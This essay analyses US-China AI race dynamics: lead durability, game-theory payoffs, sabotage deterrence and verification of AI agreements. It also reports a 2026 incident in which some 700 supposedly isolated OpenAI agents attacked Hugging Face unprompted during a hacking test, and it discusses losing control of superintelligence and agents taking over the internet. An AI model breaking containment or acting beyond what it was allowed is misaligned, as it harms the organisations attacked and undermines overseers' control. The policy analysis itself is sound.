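The nearest evidence comes from games that simulate an AI race, with players acting as governments and companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that states that had fallen behind frequently started a conflict to stop a rival from locking in its dominance, even when efforts to make the AI safe had gone well. The games suggest how people behave once they believe a lead will be decisive. They can't show whether different language would have made the players more willing to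 negotiate, because the organizers didn't vary the language.

There is also anecdotal evidence from Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, who was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when Washington released its Action Plan. The plan opens by announcing a race for "global dominance", and a Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

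### Giving up regulation for speed

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, asks whether a country that drops safety rules to move faster gets the security it wants. He calls this trade the "Regulation Sacrifice" and identifies three assumptions behind it.

- **Durable lead:** the extra speed must produce an advantage that lasts. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread quickly because they are software, and that the performance gap between US and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
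- **Low drag:** rules must slow developers down so much that removing them makes a real difference. Abiri replies that well-designed rules often help innovation by reducing legal uncertainty. He compares them with environmental standards, which he credits with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD.
- **Net strategic benefit:** speed must add more to national security than the loss of oversight takes away. Abiri replies that deregulation first makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier, then spreads the ability to make biological weapons, and eventually leads developers to deploy AGI that they can't control.

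The argument for the sacrifice needs all three claims, so one successful rebuttal would defeat it. The reply to the claim that regulation slows companies down looks weakest. Much of the research behind that reply concerns environmental regulation, and one review that Abiri cites found that such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness, which doesn't show that they help. The reply also doesn't carry over to arms control, because an international cap on training runs is meant to slow companies down, whereas a safety test might cost them little.

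The reply on strategic benefit is stronger, but it doesn't show that the stakes are low. If AGI could escape human control, the stakes are enormous and both countries share them. For a government deciding whether to negotiate, the central question is how long the lead would last, and that is the question we have figures for.

### How far ahead the leader is

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models around 7 months ahead of Chinese ones, which is roughly how long a Chinese model takes to match an earlier American one. Abiri cites the gap in scores between each country's best model, which fell from 9% in early 2024 to 2% in early 2025. Those figures come from Stanford University's AI Index, which used a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. A country can be 2% behind on such a leaderboard and still need months to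 catch up. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) gives a looser estimate, based on what most technology experts thought in mid-2025, and puts the shrinking US lead at a couple of years at most and perhaps only months.

A separate question is how far open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones. Arbel and Tokson describe one well-known case. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and said little about how it worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had mastered the same approach and released R1, an open model. That gap is for a single technique, so it doesn't show the average lag in 2026. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the Chinese models, which are mostly open, as sometimes a bit closer to the American ones and sometimes a bit further behind.

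These figures don't measure military usefulness, how many copies of a model each country can run, or what laboratories have built but not released. CEPA's *AI and arms races* argues that there is so little agreement on which statistics matter for strategic advantage that a careful selection can support any conclusion, though it finds that the mixed data point to an American lead.

Still, a lead of months seems short, and Arbel and Tokson explain why leads have been hard to keep. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Competitors can also train a model on a rival's outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies did this to its models, using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Even a release that keeps its methods secret can help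 rivals by showing them that an approach works. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader that speeds up may simply make its competitors faster too.

But several of these channels depend on the leader selling or publishing what it has. If a government kept its best system to itself, rivals couldn't distill it and might not learn that there was something to copy. They could still spy, poach employees and do their own research. Arbel and Tokson also acknowledge that a few leads have lasted decades, including those in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. These leads depend on factories, capital and know-how that is hard to write down. If the best AI increasingly depends on scarce chips and huge data centres, it may come to resemble those industries more than ordinary software.

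### From a better model to national power

Being first with an invention may matter less than using it widely. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes this argument about general-purpose technologies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In the late nineteenth century Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standardized manufacturing across American industry, helped by a broad supply of mechanical engineers. Japan led in important parts of electronics in the 1980s but didn't overtake the United States, which adopted computers across more of its economy.

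If AI follows this pattern, a few months' lead at the frontier will have little effect on the balance of power, which will depend on decades of training and investment. The two governments could then limit their most advanced systems without giving up much that matters. They would also have less reason to fear a breakout, since a rival that secretly trained a better model would still need years to make use of it.

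However, Ding's cases may not cover what worries the pessimists most. Economies absorbed electricity and computers slowly because people had to learn new skills and reorganize their work. AI that can do engineering might take over some of this adjustment and shorten the delay. And some military technologies never had to spread through an economy. A few thousand specialists could give a country the atomic bomb. Like the bomb, an AI system that found a way into an enemy's command network would not have to spread through the economy first.

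### Whether AI could widen its own lead

The past may also be a poor guide because AI could speed up AI research. Rendall and colleagues think this may already be starting, as coding agents do work for AI developers. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technological progress would be over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

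What this would do to a lead depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one. A simple model is:

dA/dt = cAʳ

A is the capability of a country's AI, c is a constant, and r measures how strongly better AI speeds up further progress. Suppose the follower's AI improves in exactly the same way as the leader's, 7 months later.

- If r is less than 1, progress becomes harder faster than AI can help, and the follower catches up in relative terms. When r is 0.5, a leader 14 months into the process is 4 times as capable as the follower, but after 70 months it is only 1.2 times as capable.
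- If r is exactly 1, capability grows exponentially and the ratio never changes. A leader whose AI doubles in capability every 7 months stays twice as capable.
- If r is more than 1, the ratio grows until something outside the model, such as a shortage of chips, stops it. When r is 2, growth becomes infinite at a finite date. One month before that date the leader is 8 times as capable as the follower, and a week before it about 30 times.

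A 7-month lead could therefore be trivial or overwhelming. Aschenbrenner's claim that a few months might be enough depends on something like the last case holding, at least for a while. Arbel and Tokson doubt this will happen, because technology usually brings diminishing returns and because the need for chips, factories and electricity will hold AI back. They say a durable lead would require exponential growth. In this model, exponential growth is enough to preserve a lead but not to widen it, which takes faster growth.

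Nobody has a reliable estimate of r, which might be above 1 while software improves quickly and fall below 1 once computing power runs short. In that case, the leader would have an enormous advantage for some months before its rival reached the same plateau. Arbel and Tokson point out that to make the advantage permanent, the leader would have to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it with annihilation. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so any of these would require dealing with the other's arsenal first.

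### Nuclear weapons and cyberattacks

Some officials share the dominance doctrine's expectation that AGI might disable a rival's nuclear arsenal, according to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who fear AGI could also locate submarines and mobile missile launchers.

James Fearon, whose work on bargaining underlies much of the case for refusal, argues that AGI would give a country neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence against a well-prepared nuclear power. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He reasons that either would be extremely complex to achieve, and that the attacker couldn't test its plan in real conditions.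 The defender could use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks and find other ways to deliver warheads. Even a country with a huge economic and conventional military advantage couldn't safely invade such a power.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and an attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is 95%. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, the attacker would need to be about 99.96% reliable against each warhead, on its first attempt.

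The calculation assumes that the failures are independent, but a successful cyberattack on a command system could disable many weapons at once. The cyber capabilities of 2026 are therefore the most relevant new evidence for the view that a lead would be decisive. In July of that year, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior...*, August 2026). The incident shows that AI agents can coordinate a serious attack on a real organization without anyone telling them to.

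Disarming a nuclear power would be far harder than attacking Hugging Face, whose business runs on the internet. Arbel and Tokson note that many of China's nuclear systems aren't networked or easily disrupted by cyberattack. OpenAI also hadn't intended the attack, so its lead over other developers had produced a capability it didn't fully control. Rogoff (2026), in *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, takes the incident as a warning that winning will matter little if it creates hazards no country can contain.

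Fearon's argument for lower stakes applies more strongly to the rivalry between the United States and China than to other countries. A country with neither nuclear weapons nor an ally willing to use them on its behalf has no comparable protection against a state with far better AI. Fearon also thinks that AGI could help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction or undermine social cohesion, and he considers this a greater danger than war between the great powers.

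On the present evidence, a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival looks unlikely. The leader would need AI that improved itself very quickly, enough secrecy to keep others from copying it, and a way to escape nuclear retaliation. If a government gave each of these a 30% chance and treated them as independent, it would put the chance of all three at just under 3%. That may not reassure the government, because a 3% chance of a huge loss is as bad, in expected value, as a certain loss 3% as large. To reassure it, sceptics would have to show that the chance is far smaller than 3%, or that an agreement would reduce it.

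### When one side changes its mind

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes strategic reality from what leaders perceive. A disarming first strike may be technically unachievable, but a government that believes its rival will soon be capable of one might still attack first. Leaders can also block an agreement over a weapon that would never have worked as hoped, as happened with missile defence at the 1986 Reykjavik summit.

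Correction of the mistake may come late. Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when governments are deeply uncertain about each other's capabilities and intentions. She thinks faster and more open development could be stabilizing because it would end this uncertainty sooner. Miles Brundage, also a contributor, replies in effect that speed is itself the danger, since fierce competition makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. Competition could also make them less open, which would undermine Kreps's remedy.

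Suppose the evidence persuades one government, State A, that racing alone would bring only a modest advantage. With the payoffs used earlier for modest stakes, A should still race if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that B believes in a decisive prize and will therefore race whatever happens. If A also thinks that falling behind would be ruinous, perhaps because B would try to use its lead in a war, an 8% chance is enough.

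B may also have changed its mind without A knowing. Each government would then race because it suspected the other still believed a lead would be decisive, so doubts that Washington and Beijing kept private would not help diplomacy.

Neither government can convince the other just by announcing that it no longer believes a lead in AI would be decisive. A leader trying to lull its rival, or a follower hoping to slow the leader down, would say the same thing. Scharre suggests that costly signals, such as investment in safety research and testing, may persuade other states better than statements do. But a country trying to win would also want AI that works reliably, so spending on testing can't prove that it has given up on a decisive lead. Forgoing something that only matters if a lead would be decisive, such as a very large secret training run, and letting the rival confirm it would be more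 convincing.

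## The case that very high stakes are a reason to negotiate

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would let one state dominate all the others, racing to build it may be the most dangerous thing a government could do. They assume, as supporters of a race already do, that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. They don't defend either assumption, so the argument won't persuade anyone who thinks the stakes are low, but Aschenbrenner, who supports a race, can't easily dismiss it.

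### What follows from a decisive prize

A rival that expected an American project to cancel its nuclear deterrent might start the kind of pre-emptive war already described, attacking data centres and chip factories in the hope of keeping the conflict limited. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might escape this danger:

- The rival might not realize what superintelligence could do. But then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
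- The project might stay secret. But it would need huge data centres and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide.
- The rival might expect to win and so see no need to attack. But it would expect this only in a very close race, in which nobody could afford to stop for safety checks.

Aschenbrenner wants a long lead partly to allow time for such checks, but a long lead would give the rival its strongest incentive to attack.

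Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence, but they argue that a decisive advantage makes the risk worse in two ways. A system that could defeat the armed forces of every great power would be just as dangerous to its makers if it stopped obeying them. And a lead would probably be decisive only if capabilities grew very quickly, which would also leave little time to work out how to control the system.

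Winning the race could also destroy what the winner was trying to protect. Katzke and Futerman, like Amadori and colleagues, worry that the few people in charge of the system could use it to seize power at home. This is a strong reason for citizens to oppose a race, but probably a weaker one for leaders, some of whom would expect to control the system.

### Prisoner's dilemmas and trust dilemmas

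A supporter of racing could accept all of this and still call the race unavoidable. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. The invented payoffs below have this structure.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 10, B 10 | A 0, B 12 |
| A races | A 12, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

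Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of a race turn it into a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. These are their numbers:

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 10, B 10 | A 0, B 2 |
| A races | A 2, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

The only difference is that racing alone is worth 2 instead of 12, because the winner may face a war, an uncontrollable machine or a coup. Mutual restraint is then stable, since neither side gains by abandoning it. But mutual racing is also stable, so governments that distrust each other can still end up racing.

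With these payoffs, A should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that B will do the same. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect. But this depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for a state that holds back alone, which is only slightly worse than the payoff of 1 when both race. If holding back alone has a payoff of −50 instead, A must be about 86% sure that B will hold back. A very low payoff is plausible given Katzke and Futerman's own premise that a state's worst outcome is being at a rival's mercy. They could reply that a race may end just as badly. With mutual racing at −49 and holding back alone at −50, the threshold falls back to one in nine.

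Their own example shows how a government could knowingly put human survival at risk. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20% chance that China will, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control, so it builds. An agreement would change the decision if it brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

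### Deterrence through sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the prospect of attack that alarms Katzke and Futerman could also keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They expect a great power to sabotage any rival that comes close to a monopoly on superintelligence, since it would be in danger whether the rival controlled the system or lost control of it. If every government knows this, none will try to gain a monopoly. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and believe it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

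Sabotage could escalate in steps. A state's spies would find out what a rival was building, and then its hackers or insiders would quietly spoil the rival's training runs, much as the Stuxnet computer worm was meant to disrupt Iran's uranium enrichment. If that failed, the state could openly attack data centres or their power plants, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think defence would be impractical. Burying a giant data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

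In the prisoner's dilemma above, sabotage makes racing alone less attractive. If a sabotaged project is worth nothing, A should prefer mutual restraint once it thinks sabotage has more than a one-in-six chance of succeeding. If winning is worth 100 instead of 12, that chance has to exceed 90%, so deterrence also becomes harder as the stakes rise.

Keeping a MAIM standoff stable would take a good deal of negotiation, even though Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM needs no lengthy treaty talks. They also dismiss a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban and nobody could check compliance. But rivals would still need to distinguish a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service and make clear how they would respond to each. Hendrycks and colleagues also want formal understandings against fortified data centres, comparable to the 1972 treaty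 limiting American and Soviet missile defences. They think the threat of sabotage would make serious talks possible by giving each side leverage to demand inspections, which a state hoping to build more capable AI would accept to avoid an attack.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether MAIM would stop the relevant advances. It also argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues' argument that defence is impractical partly answers this, but it depends on projects staying large, concentrated and easy to find.

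It is also hard to know when to act, because research can turn into a bid for dominance gradually, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. A government that strikes early may hit a harmless project and start the war it feared, but if it waits, it may act too late. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining thresholds for action among the "wicked problems", which have no purely technical solution. Until rivals agree on those thresholds, one side could see an act of sabotage as deterrence while the other sees it as aggression.

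### How much danger is enough

Adding a shared catastrophe to the earlier sum for rational refusal gives a rough idea of how dangerous a race must look before a government prefers an agreement. Let k be its estimate of the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe costing each side C. It refuses the agreement if

(1 − k)[qW + (1 − q)L] − kC > A

As before, q is its estimated chance of winning, W and L are the values of winning and losing, and A is the value of the agreement. Suppose again that L is −W and A is 10. Suppose also that C is 500 and the agreement would remove the danger completely. The table shows the value of k above which the agreement is better.

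| Government's estimate of its chance of winning | Prize worth 100 | Prize worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | Agreement is better even with no danger | 2% |
| 60% | 2% | 27% |
| 80% | 9% | 54% |

Shared danger can therefore make governments want an agreement again, even when both are badly overconfident. If each puts its own chance of winning at 80%, both should prefer the agreement once they put the chance of catastrophe above 9%. But if the prize is ten times as large, they should prefer it only if they think catastrophe is more likely than not.

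Some of that increase comes from keeping C at 500. When the prize is 1,000, losing the race costs 1,000, so the right-hand column represents a government that thinks defeat is twice as bad as the catastrophe. If the catastrophe is five times as bad as defeat, as in the left-hand column, the 54% drops to about 11%. People who expect a catastrophe to kill everyone find the case for negotiating overwhelming.

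The agreement also has to work. If it removed only half the danger, the threshold for the smaller prize would rise from 9% to 16%.

### Why leaders may be unmoved

A leader may not believe in the danger. President Trump has called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*. But Fortune (2026) reported in July that his administration had spent two months restricting advanced models, which suggests a more complicated view. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Export controls are mainly a response to what foreigners might do with a technology, so they don't show that officials fear losing control of American systems. Official views can change quickly, as they did after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared earlier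 in 2026.

Other leaders may accept that AI is dangerous but trust themselves to handle it. Trump said in September that the only safeguard AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to the Polish report *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"* (TVN24). US House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). If each government thinks it would be more careful than its rival, each can see winning the race as a way to make AI safe.

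A leader could also believe in the danger and still think that losing is worse. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. They compare this with the standard of the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A government that applied Compton's standard would find every threshold in the table far too high.

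The two governments may also fear different things. TVN24 reports that Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. In September his minister of state security, Chen Yixin, accused hostile forces of using AI to wage a propaganda war on China and described models made by Anthropic and OpenAI as weapons. Fear of uncontrolled AI gives both countries a reason to agree, but fear of each other's AI gives them a reason to build more of their own.

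### Calls to slow down in 2026

Many of the people building these systems want governments to prepare for a slowdown. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories did not ask for an immediate pause, but they asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that society may need "the option to buy time" (Reece, 2026). One signatory, Micah Carroll of OpenAI, wrote that in an international race to the bottom, it was likely that "no nation will win, and we will all lose together" (Deseret News, 2026).

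OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within a day, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma in its headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), but their endorsement fits a trust dilemma equally well. Companies in either situation would welcome a rule that bound everyone, but only those in a trust dilemma would keep a voluntary promise as long as their rivals kept theirs.

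Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must slow the improvement of their models without halting training. His first reason is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. His second is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which convinced him that a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could do catastrophic damage. He worries that such a group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

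His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
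- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei also wants to keep China behind. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the essay he asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* quotes his hope that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", the period in which he thinks AI will matter most geopolitically. Anthropic had already argued in May that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

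Beijing's response was hostile. An editorial in the state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). In the other Global Times article, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang called it contradictory to say that global pacing requires China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. State media had an obvious interest in attacking the export controls, but the objection is serious. Amodei could answer that China will be more willing to agree if it has less chance of winning. That may be true, but China would be agreeing to stay behind during the years he considers most important, which raises the commitment problem again.

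Bauschard (2026), who shares Amodei's wish for strong democracies, asks in *The Race to What?* why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. Katzke and Futerman had already made this argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. They also cited Amodei's 2024 call for democracies to seek "robust military superiority" through AI as the sort of statement that would alarm Beijing and Moscow.

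The United States might be able to slow down for a while without a deal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the country has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and argues that this advantage matters more than a few months' lead in research. The advantage could shrink if export controls failed, and it would matter less if China pooled its computing power and American companies could not. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not closely follow American work, for example through distillation. Because slower American progress would give Chinese companies less to follow, ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated research to shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

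These estimates weaken the claim that any slowdown would let China win. But even a lead of 13 or 14 months would only just cover the shorter of the delays Amodei hopes for, so a two-year delay would probably require China to slow down too. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to draw up joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities, and to start preparing ways to verify compliance.

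## The case that verification and trust, not stakes, are the obstacle

A government may want limits on AI and still refuse to sign because it can't tell whether its rival would keep to them. Fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation for such refusals, but a state that wanted to prove its compliance could let inspectors in. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain why states seldom do.

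### Inspections that reveal too little or too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections must make detection likely enough to deter cheating. Inspections must also keep enough hidden that the inspecting state would rather honour the deal than use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces. A visit to check that a base holds no banned missiles also shows the visitors how to attack the base. If any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side would endanger the other, the two can't make a deal that both want.

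In their model, one state can arm in secret while the other watches. The first state resists the temptation if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that one round of secret arming produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the other side notices a round that fails. S is what the two save by avoiding an arms race or a war, G is the value of the weapon compared with being punished, k is the cost of arming and δ is the weight the state puts on the future. The left side is the reward that cheating puts at risk, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating.

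A more valuable weapon (a larger G) requires closer monitoring. But Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, some level of imperfect monitoring would always support a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. Suppose one state could quickly acquire a decisive weapon and the other could respond only slowly. The slower state would face this danger with or without an agreement, so an agreement that gave it prompt warning would leave it no worse off and would save both sides the cost of racing. On this theory, high stakes alone can't block arms control.

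Iraq is a striking example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, whose access could also endanger Saddam Hussein. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

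Better inspection methods can ease the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it couldn't accept them at its own plants. It reached agreement with the Soviet Union in 1987, after American negotiators designed narrower checks. One was a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

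### Telling military from civilian use

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended the theory in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They ask how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
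|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to tell apart | Few obstacles (long-range missiles from about 1970) | States restrict visits or rely on their own intelligence (warships, aircraft) |
| Military use is hard to tell apart | States need close inspection but can tolerate it (nuclear technology) | "Dead zone" (cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites from about 1970) |

Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies. Of the five that spent time in the dead zone, only biotechnology produced an arms control agreement while it was there. That agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, had serious verification problems, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it.

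The difficulty of verifying limits on a technology can also change over time. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the United States wanted to inspect both. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos while the space rockets stood on well-known launch pads, and the United States stopped asking for inspections.

AI is not among the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe place it in the dead zone in their conclusion. They expect military and civilian systems to look the same from outside and to spread through both armed forces and industry. They suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what they build, but admit that others would then discover a violation only after the damage was done. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is just as pessimistic and calls AI software "unobservable". Coe and Vaynman's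 theory has no fixed place for AI. Their nearest example is cyber weapons, which they expect to be harder to limit than equally powerful warships because warships are large and look different from civilian vessels.

How hard an AI agreement is to verify depends on what inspectors have to look for. Finding out whether a company is training a model for tanks or for tutoring might require access to its code and data. With a limit on all large training runs, inspectors wouldn't need to know a model's purpose, and large runs need a lot of visible equipment. In Coe and Vaynman's example from between the world wars, a ban on making any motor vehicles would have been easier to check than a ban on tanks alone, but it might have hurt the economy too much. A cap on AI training has the same drawback. It is easier to verify partly because it also forbids harmless work.

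### How good detection has to be

Suppose, as before, that an agreement is worth 10 to each side (A) and winning the race is worth W. A government that cheats wins unless its rival catches it in time, in which case both return to an even race worth 0. If p is the chance of catching it in time, cheating is worth (1 − p)W, so the government keeps its word only if

A ≥ (1 − p)W

The table shows how large p has to be, first on these assumptions and then with one of them changed.

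| Value of winning (W) | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement worth 10 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Agreement worth 10, and a cheat who is caught also loses 100 | 8% | 45% | 90% |
| Agreement worth a fifth of the prize | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Stakes and verification are therefore linked. The required level of detection never reaches 100%, which agrees with Coe and Vaynman's result, but 99% may be more than any inspectorate could achieve. Punishment can partly make up for weak detection, but punishing a nuclear power that is close to a decisive lead would be dangerous. Finke assumes that the main penalty for breaking an agreement would be damage to a state's reputation, unless the parties can switch off each other's AI hardware.

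Suppose, in the same example, that an inspection regime that catches cheating with probability p also gives the inspecting government information worth 12p to it if it abandons the deal and races. It will stay in only if 12p is no more than 10, so p can't exceed 83%. When the prize is 20, any value of p between 50% and 83% works. When the prize is 100, deterring cheating requires a p of at least 90%, so no value works. Higher stakes rule out the deal here because they require inspections that reveal too much.

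### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. It is a working paper from RAND, an American research organization, and had not been peer reviewed when it appeared.

| Check | What it could detect | What it could expose | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
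| Security features inside chips | Work that differs from what the operator declared | Potentially everything the chip runs | Some versions are common, but rivals couldn't yet trust them |
| Taps on the links between chips | Data traffic that doesn't match the declared work | Models, data and code, unless the analysis is confidential | Needs new devices and methods of analysis |
| Power meters and similar sensors | More computing than the operator declared | Little by themselves, but repeating a sample of the work requires code and data | Needs better sensors and tests |
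| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Other secrets that staff disclose | Could start soon |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Other secrets that staff let slip | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Whatever spies find | Already in use |

Baker and colleagues think each method could eventually verify compliance by itself, but they expect that states could get around the checks that rely on chips and sensors until research advances a good deal. Six independent checks that each had an even chance of catching a cheat would have about a 98% chance of catching it between them, enough for a prize of 100 and almost enough for 1,000. But real checks may fail together. If employees are loyal to their government, for example, whistleblowing, interviews and foreign spying all become less effective. A cheat would also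 look for the weakest point, so excellent monitoring of declared data centres is of little use if a secret one would escape notice.

Other proposals are designed to reveal less about what goes on inside a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that monitors the link between a data centre and the outside world, much as the missile sensor of 1987 monitored a factory's exit instead of the whole factory. The device would help establish what a declared data centre had done, but other checks would be needed to determine whether that work was allowed. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let inspectors slow the connections between chips so that the chips could run existing models but not train large new ones. Measurements of power, heat and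 network traffic from outside the building would provide further clues.

Limits on AI research would need much more intrusive checks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers software that would scan users' requests and models' answers for forbidden research. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so the scanning would give high confidence only if it covered nearly all the relevant computing clusters. Few governments would let a rival help monitor so much of what their scientists and officials do.

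Some of the most ambitious ideas are the least developed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model still need research. It reports that nobody has built a prototype of a system in which several countries must approve a training run before it can start.

### Finding hidden data centres

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight sets of proposals and concluded that hidden chips were the weak point. Governments could follow new chips from the factory because very few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines needed to print them. Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million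 advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

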